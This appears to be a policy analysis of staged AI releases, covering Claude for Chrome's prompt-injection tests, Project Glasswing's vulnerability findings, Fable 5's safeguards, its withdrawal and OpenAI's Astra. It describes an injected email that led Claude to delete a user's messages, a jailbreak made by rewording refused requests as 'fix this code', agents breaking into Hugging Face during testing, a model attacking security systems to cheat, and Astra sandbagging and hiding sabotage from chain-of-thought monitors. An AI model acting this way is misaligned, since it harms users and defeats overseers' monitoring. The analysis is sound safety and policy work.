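In August 2025, Anthropic began a preview of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Anthropic designed the preview around a known weakness and started with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose computers did not handle anything safety-critical or sensitive.

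The weakness is called prompt injection. A model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, so it can mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction. An attacker can put such a sentence in a page, an email or a document, often where a person won't see it, such as in white text on a white background. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude was supposed to process a user's inbox, which included an email imitating a message from an employer. The email contained a request to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and a claim that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude followed these instructions and deleted the user's messages.

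Choosing trustworthy testers limits this kind of preview less than it limits a search for misuse, because the attackers are not among the testers. Even a careful user can open a page that contains a hidden instruction.

Other features of the pilot did make it less informative. Anthropic advised testers to start with sites they trusted and avoid those with financial, legal or medical information. It also blocked Claude from some risky categories of site, including financial services and pirated content. Criminals had little reason to write attacks for a tool with only 1,000 users when they could wait until it had millions.

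### Attack rates in Anthropic's tests

Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without new defenses, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic then improved the standing instructions that Claude receives before each task and added other protections, including classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. The success rate fell to 11.2%. In a separate test of four browser-only attack types, such as those using form fields that people can't see, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

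Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a tool without fully reliable protection. He also noted that Anthropic had measured the rate in autonomous mode, which it did not recommend. In the default mode, Claude asked the user before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data, so a tester who read these questions carefully could stop an attack.

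The pilot was likely to produce few successful attacks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the 1,000 testers browsed for 50 hours and encountered a hidden instruction once every 10,000 hours on average. The group would encounter about five attacks. If 11.2% of attacks worked, there would be a 57% chance that none succeeded during the pilot. Anthropic could still learn from the failed attacks if its systems detected them.

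In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan and published results from a different test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques that had worked before and got 100 attempts in each test environment. These results can't be compared with the 11.2% from August because the attacks were different. In the November test, the attack success rate fell from 10.7% for the older model, Sonnet 4, with the old safeguards to 1.4% for the new model, Opus 4.5, with improved ones. Most of the drop came from the improved safeguards. They lowered the rate to 2.0% without a change of model, while switching to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards lowered it only to 7.6%.

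Anthropic said that an attack success rate of around 1% was a meaningful risk. At 1.4%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

By the time Anthropic released the extension on all its paid plans in 2026, its newest models resisted every attack in the original evaluation, so the company retired that evaluation. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results on a harder evaluation, with attacks from professional red-teamers. There, Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, nearly 12 times the rate Anthropic had published that November. The two tests probably differ in more than the strength of the attacks, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows how much a low failure rate depends on which attacks the tester thought of.

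| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded without the new safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 test cases, August 2025 | Claude in autonomous mode | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Four browser-specific attack types, August 2025 | Claude | 35.7% | 0% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with 2025 safeguards |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with 2026 safeguards |

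Even with the new safeguards, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios where Anthropic judged that they could do little harm.

None of these rates measures what happened to the pilot's users. Anthropic had said that internal testing could not reproduce the way people browse, and it hoped the pilot would reveal unsafe behavior and attacks that its own tests had missed. At general release, it said it trained Claude on a growing library of attacks from its automated attackers, external red-teamers and "real-world monitoring." It did not say in that announcement how many attacks came from monitoring, or whether any tester lost data or money. The pilot may have helped a good deal, but Anthropic could have produced all the published rates without outside users.

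The released version also differs from the one most pilot users presumably tried, because a classifier now approves actions it classifies as safe unless the user switches this off. Results from users who approved risky steps themselves can't show how well the classifier works without human approval.

### Flaws found through Project Glasswing

Glasswing's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic reported that by May 22, 2026, about six weeks after the program was announced, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over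 ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

Outsiders could check little of this. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a repair becomes available, to give users time to update. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of an unrepaired flaw, but an attacker would probably gain little from knowing how many flaws each partner had found and repaired.

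Anthropic publishes a partial safeguard against exaggeration. It lists a cryptographic fingerprint in a public ledger for each flaw it has reported or plans to report in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read). When it later reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding after listing it, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

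The best evidence on the quality of the findings comes from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. By May 22, six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. They rated nearly a third of the real flaws as less serious than the model had.

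Anthropic estimated that it had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code by multiplying all 6,202 findings by 62.4%. This assumes that the unchecked findings are as likely to be real, serious flaws as the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the true number would be lower.

Newer figures are much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (October 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that partners had confirmed at least 129,000 vulnerabilities from April through July. The company's scans of open-source code had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical.

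Anthropic called this a likely undercount because only some partners had answered its survey, and it expected the true impact to be at least five times as high. That may be right, but if the partners who answered were the ones who had used the model most, the others would have found fewer flaws each, and scaling up the survey results proportionally would overstate the total.

### How many flaws were repaired

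Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. By May 22, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Anthropic said the number of fixes was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and there were too few people to do the work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

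Anthropic also wrote that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to repair on average. This average presumably covers only bugs that maintainers had already repaired, so it would leave out the slowest cases.

Later counts include flaws of every severity, so they are not comparable with the 75 of 530. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives May 22 figures that are comparable with these later counts. The November figures come from the same dashboard, which now counts the findings of several Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

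| Open-source findings, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers repaired 532, which is more than six new reports for every repair. The share of reported flaws that were repaired about doubled, but the number without a known repair about tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some reports may be mistaken, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check, as maintainers sometimes request. A repair also doesn't protect people who haven't installed the update.

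The security company VulnCheck was much more critical. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, only 15 more than in early September. He compared this with all 37,966 findings and called it "a staggering failure."

Comparing repairs with candidate findings is too harsh. A finding counts as a candidate before anyone has checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), and maintainers can't be expected to repair flaws that nobody has reported. The dashboard also gives a total of 629 repairs, which is higher than the ledger's. The ledger may lag because it identifies a flaw's project only when the disclosure period ends. Even 629 repairs is disappointing, though, if the aim was to repair most open-source flaws before attackers had a similar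 model.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's, also noted that outsiders can see only the program's open-source work. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly fixes it, the fix never appears on the dashboard. Companies can probably fix their own code much faster than volunteers can, as Mozilla did with its 271 flaws. The program may therefore have gone much better inside the partner companies than the public record suggests, but outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's account.

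Garrity also questioned how 94.2% of checked findings could be valid when the ledger listed roughly 1,650 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the flaw is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. A duplicate can therefore be valid but useless to the maintainer who reads it. Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws first if reports waited too long. If that explains most of the duplicates, attackers may also be finding some of these flaws, and defenders' head start is shrinking.

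Reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are also hard to reconcile with a rate of 94.2%. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports by November. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided.

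Both results can be correct, because curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. To use invented numbers, if a model raised ten false alarms in every program, 91% of its reports would be valid in a program with 100 real flaws it could detect, but only 23% in a program with three. The maintainer of a well-checked program therefore can't use an average over hundreds of projects to predict how many reports will waste time.

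VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credited Anthropic with finding, and argued that this undermined the company's warnings of danger. But a successful head start for defenders would also result in few attacks, since it would let them repair flaws before attackers learned of them. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require data on how often attackers exploit comparable flaws that other people found and repaired equally fast.

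### How much the restricted model contributed

Members got both a new model and a large budget for using it, so a rise in the number of flaws found doesn't show which mattered. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), an outside review, distinguishes between two skills that people often confuse, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in).

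To measure how well models write exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

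*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government laboratory AISI, also reported significant progress on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in full in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten times.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in public records for 21 well-known organizations. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This supports the partners' claim that they were finding many more flaws, and it does not depend on Anthropic's own counts. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

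The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier if someone has already pointed the model to the right code, so this wouldn't prove that those models could have found the flaws alone. Curl is a better test, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview at first found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools.

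Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered most. That could save defenders a lot of time, since people have to check every report. The model can often confirm that a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it, so its ability to write exploits also helps it find flaws.

The model's clearest advance was in writing exploits, which is a good reason to keep it from attackers. The findings are weaker evidence that defenders needed this particular model. A company with old, rarely checked software might have found thousands of flaws with a public model and a large enough budget. Some support for this comes from Anthropic, which reports that customers of Claude Security, a product for scanning and repairing code, used the public model Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in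 their own software in three weeks.

A fair test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and code, then count the real flaws each found. Mozilla's comparison comes close, but its two searches covered different versions of Firefox, and the second may have had a larger budget.

### What Glasswing revealed about misuse

Even if every flaw the partners found was real and serious, the findings would only be evidence that early access gives defenders a head start. They would not be evidence that it makes public use of the model safer, because defenders' requests reveal little about what attackers would ask for.

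Two partners, Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks, noticed that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, according to Epoch AI. A flaw that looks harmless on its own may therefore need repair sooner than its rating suggests. Mozilla, another partner, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new kinds of flaws. These observations help defenders set priorities and give Anthropic a better idea of how much damage attackers could do with the model.

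Anthropic's progress reports of May and June describe no case in which a partner misused the model. This is unsurprising, because Anthropic had picked the partners to defend important systems. The group that used the model without permission was not part of the program. The reports also describe no case in which the model itself did something harmful during a partner's work, though partners may have reported such cases privately.

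When Anthropic announced Glasswing in April, it said it would introduce and improve new safeguards against misuse with an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk, rather than through Glasswing. This was sensible, because a public model's users include people who try to get around its safeguards. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

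By October, Anthropic was relying on evaluations when it offered reduced safeguards to more security teams. The Hacker News reported that Opus 5.5's ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks in a test set at the first prompt. The safeguards for the most limited of the three vetted tiers blocked 46, and those for the middle tier blocked none. Anthropic said these evaluations gave it confidence that it could extend access safely. The tasks can show whether each tier's safeguards block what Anthropic intends. But an attacker can reword a refused request or split it into harmless-looking parts, and a fixed set of 50 tasks gives little idea of how often that would work.

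## How findings led to release, delay or withdrawal

The sixth claim in the safety argument is that the maker acts on what it learns before broad release. This doesn't happen automatically. A user complained about Bing Chat's hostility more than two months before it made the news. A maker is more likely to act if it settles beforehand which findings would end or prolong the restriction and who decides. Tesla said only that more owners would get its software over time. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI set somewhat clearer conditions for their strongest models, but the US government overrode one of their decisions within three days.

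### Anthropic's condition for general release

On May 22, 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. It planned a general release once it had built far stronger safeguards, which it still had not done by June 2. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and called its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release."

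Anthropic had at least stated a condition for release in advance, but the condition included no number, so on June 2 an outsider could not have told whether release was a week or a year away. The company was probably close to release by then. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, and by June 5 outsiders had made about 100,000 attempts to defeat very similar safeguards.

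Anthropic also seems to have relaxed its goal of making the safeguards precise. On June 2, it had described the difficulty as making them "both strong and precise enough," but by its own account it released safeguards that were stricter than ideal because it wanted to get the model out quickly. Blocking nearly everything related to hacking is much easier than blocking only what helps an attacker, which may explain how the company went from "not yet" to "ready" in seven days.

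### What the tests showed

Fable 5's safeguards check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. To catch hacking requests, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the answer. When an answer is blocked, in most products the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice.

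In Anthropic's early data, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of the people affected are probably honest. Suppose 1 in 10,000 sessions is an attack and the safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions. They would interrupt 400 of every 10,000 sessions, and at least 399 of those would be harmless.

Before the release, Anthropic and outside testers looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once, is the most dangerous kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these results:

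| Tester | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Got Fable 5 to complete 5% of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its ordinary safeguards |
| Public bug bounty | Two jailbreaks for single tasks in about 100,000 attempts, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Private bug bounty | No successful jailbreak in 2,000 attempts on Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs, a security firm | Got Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw, after five days of adapting an earlier attack |
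| AISI, the British government laboratory | Got answers to single hacking questions within hours, and some multi-step attacks after about two more days |

The bug bounties are weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests, because participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. AISI's result is the most worrying. AISI was still testing at the time of release and was working on changes that might let it complete long attacks.

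Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It planned to detect and fix successful jailbreaks before anyone used them widely. A more cautious company would have let AISI finish testing, though waiting until skilled testers run out of ideas might mean never releasing, since they can nearly always find something more.

Project Glasswing seems to have contributed little to this decision. Anthropic based its case for the cybersecurity safeguards on tests in which people and programs attacked them. In the launch post, it cited the work of Glasswing's members as evidence of the good such models can do. The members may have helped indirectly, since Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples of forbidden requests and did not say where those examples came from.

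Anthropic also made the decision itself. Outside evaluators contribute to its launch decisions, but its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment.

### Withdrawal after three days

On June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Fortune (2026). The department relied on a 2018 export control law, and an expert cited by teiss, a security news site, said the department had never used that power.

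The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who then described the researchers' method in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

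Anthropic said that in one case the model also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. That code may have been a script for testing a repair, because such scripts often try to trigger the original flaw. This overlap makes it difficult for a classifier to separate defense from attack.

Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same work. The officials answered that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. They also cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, according to teiss. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the reported flaw. A member of Congress later asked whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the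 White House. Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler would not confirm it and said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call, according to S&P Global.

These concerns need different remedies. A better classifier can close a gap in the safeguards, but it can't restore an official's trust in the company or stop a spy who has an approved account. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, so the company could not tell from it what would end the suspension.

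A person close to Anthropic told teiss that the government had also helped test Fable 5 before the release and had approved it. If that is true, officials changed their minds within days because of a new finding. A regulator should be able to reverse an approval in this way, but the reversal is easier to defend if the regulator has published a standard that the finding violates.

### The security experts' objections

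More than 125 security leaders, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter against the order. They argued that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good," according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They also pointed out that the order did not cover OpenAI's comparable tools. Moussouris argued that asking a model to fix code is ordinary defensive work, and that no developer could block it without making the model worse at defense.

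Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. An attacker therefore gained almost nothing from the jailbreak in the cases the researchers tried.

Those cases don't fully settle the matter. The flaws were simple, so the test could not show what Fable 5 would produce from the same wording on difficult code, where its underlying model is much stronger than Haiku. The researchers had also gotten past a refusal just by rewording the request. Moussouris acknowledged that most signatories had not read the report, so the number of signatories is better evidence about how security professionals use these models than about this particular jailbreak.

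Amazon was a member of Project Glasswing, whose members had been using Mythos Preview for two months, but without the safeguards that Amazon's researchers later got around. If Anthropic had given members Fable 5 a few weeks before everyone else, Amazon's researchers might have found the problem while only about 200 organizations had access. Some customers did try Fable 5 early, but the results Anthropic described from them concern how well the model works. The payments company Stripe, for example, reported that a software migration took a day instead of the two months a team would have needed.

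### How the models came back

On June 26, the government allowed a small group of approved users to regain access to Mythos 5 first, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. This order makes sense if officials trusted a few known users more than they trusted safeguards against millions of unknown ones. It was unclear at the time what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

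The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce." Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. By Anthropic's account, the government's AI testing center had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the suspension is harder to justify, because officials had considered the old safeguards inadequate.

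The new classifier also interrupts more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that defenders do this kind of work every day and that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos. The finding led to a change before the model returned, but the change may have hindered defenders more than attackers, who could already get the same help from other models.

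### Rules for the next dispute

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
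- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could obtain the technique

The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain, given what the eight other models could do, and probably low on ease, because the researchers needed several manual steps. But it would score high on discoverability, since anyone can ask a model to fix code. A company that cares mostly about capability gain could therefore disagree with an official who cares mostly about discoverability. The June proposal did not include a method for combining the scores. Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but it did not name a score at which it would withdraw a model.

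Similarly, the voluntary 30-day review in the executive order of June 2 has no public pass mark, and the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have one either. Companies that complete the review can't be sure that the government won't later use its compulsory export powers.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, plus staff and computing power for tests. It also asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted Congress to create a process with clear rules and consistent standards. Anthropic has an obvious interest in predictable rules, as do the hospitals and utilities that lose a defensive tool when a model is suddenly withdrawn.

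### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI had defined in advance what would make a model too dangerous for an ordinary release. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

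On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach this level. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

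Part of that delay followed an accident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test of other OpenAI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then built a test based on the incident. The test gave a model a very hard task and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI learned from the failure before release, but the failure happened in its own testing, not among early users.

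Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers also screen requests, so not all of the remaining 8.5% would have succeeded.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm," but it has not said how small the risk must be. Its rule for restricting a model was thus much more specific than its rule for releasing one, as had been the case at Anthropic. An outsider can much more easily dispute whether Astra met the two conditions for "Critical" than whether the risk was sufficiently small.

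OpenAI released Astra two days later, first to a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak program, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days might reveal faults as obvious as Tesla's sudden braking, but few rarer ones. The weeks of delay before the launch probably did much more for safety than the staged launch.

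OpenAI released Astra despite at least one unwelcome finding. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehavior. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI went ahead because the model broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests. That decision may have been reasonable, but a rule written in advance would have been useful for this kind of finding.

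OpenAI limited Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Its next planned step was to offer them to members of Daybreak Blue, its less permissive tier for vetted defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, "including defensive cybersecurity," and could interrupt long tasks that seemed unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review a paused action and continue, but for developers using the API, the task stops.

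### From early access to permanent tiers

When Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April, its members had a model that nobody else could use. By June, the public and the members received the same underlying model on the same day, with different safeguards. Anthropic did the same in November 2026, releasing Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to approved organizations. In September, Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* noted that Google, like Anthropic, kept its most capable hacking configurations behind separate access tiers.

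Anthropic has also begun to divide access by profession, which resembles professional licensing more than a trial. Its June plans included a program to give selected biology researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

A tier that opens on the same day as the public version can't help prepare that version for release, but it might help with later ones. Anthropic uses the traffic it retains partly to find harmless requests that its classifiers block by mistake. Requests from vetted defenders are useful for this because nearly all of them should be harmless.

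Anthropic hopes to narrow the safeguards over time, which would make some restricted abilities public. In June, it gave no measure for deciding when an ability is safe enough to release. Without one, a temporary precaution can easily become permanent, because someone at the company would have to take responsibility for lifting it, while the people disadvantaged by keeping it are outside the company.

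The longer an access tier stays open, the more likely it is that an outsider will get in. If a program has a 1% chance each month of letting in an outsider, the chance that this happens at least once is about 11% over a year and 30% over three years. A maker that turns early access into a permanent tier therefore needs better monitoring than it needed for a trial of a few months.

### How much a head start is worth

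A restriction can still be useful if it teaches the maker nothing, because it gives defenders time. The value of that time depends on how fast they repair flaws. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining flaws in every fixed period, which is called the half-life. The share still open when attackers catch up is then:

share still open = 0.5^(head start ÷ half-life)

The table applies the formula to both ends of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected its rivals to need.

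| Half-life of unrepaired flaws | Still open after 6 months | Still open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% |

Companies that repair their own software may be near the top of the table, while open-source projects appear to be near the bottom. At the pace of known repairs between May and November, open-source maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the flaws Anthropic had already reported. The real situation is probably better, because the count misses some repairs and maintainers presumably fix the worst flaws first.

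In this model, halving the half-life has the same effect as doubling the head start. Anthropic has little influence over when its rivals catch up, but it can pay for repairs. In June, it planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them, and to help open-source maintainers handle the reports. According to Moussouris, the White House launched a federal clearinghouse in July to coordinate scanning and repairs.

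The head start may also be shorter than Anthropic expected. OpenAI released Astra less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits, while Anthropic had measured 69% for Mythos Preview. The companies may have run the test differently, and OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. Astra also came with safeguards, so its release did not give attackers its full capabilities. The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model without effective safeguards, most likely one whose weights anyone can download. In June, Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to reach that level within months.

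Until attackers have an equivalent model, delaying release holds back both them and the great majority of defenders, who are outside the program. After that, further delay hurts only the defenders. This suggests a maker should set two conditions for ending a restriction, one based on its own safeguards and one based on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's condition in the spring covered only its safeguards.

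A serious drawback of the second condition is that the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them if each releases its model as soon as a rival does. A developer could reduce this danger by lifting restrictions only on tasks that freely available models can already do, and by testing those models itself, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, instead of relying on a competitor's announcement.
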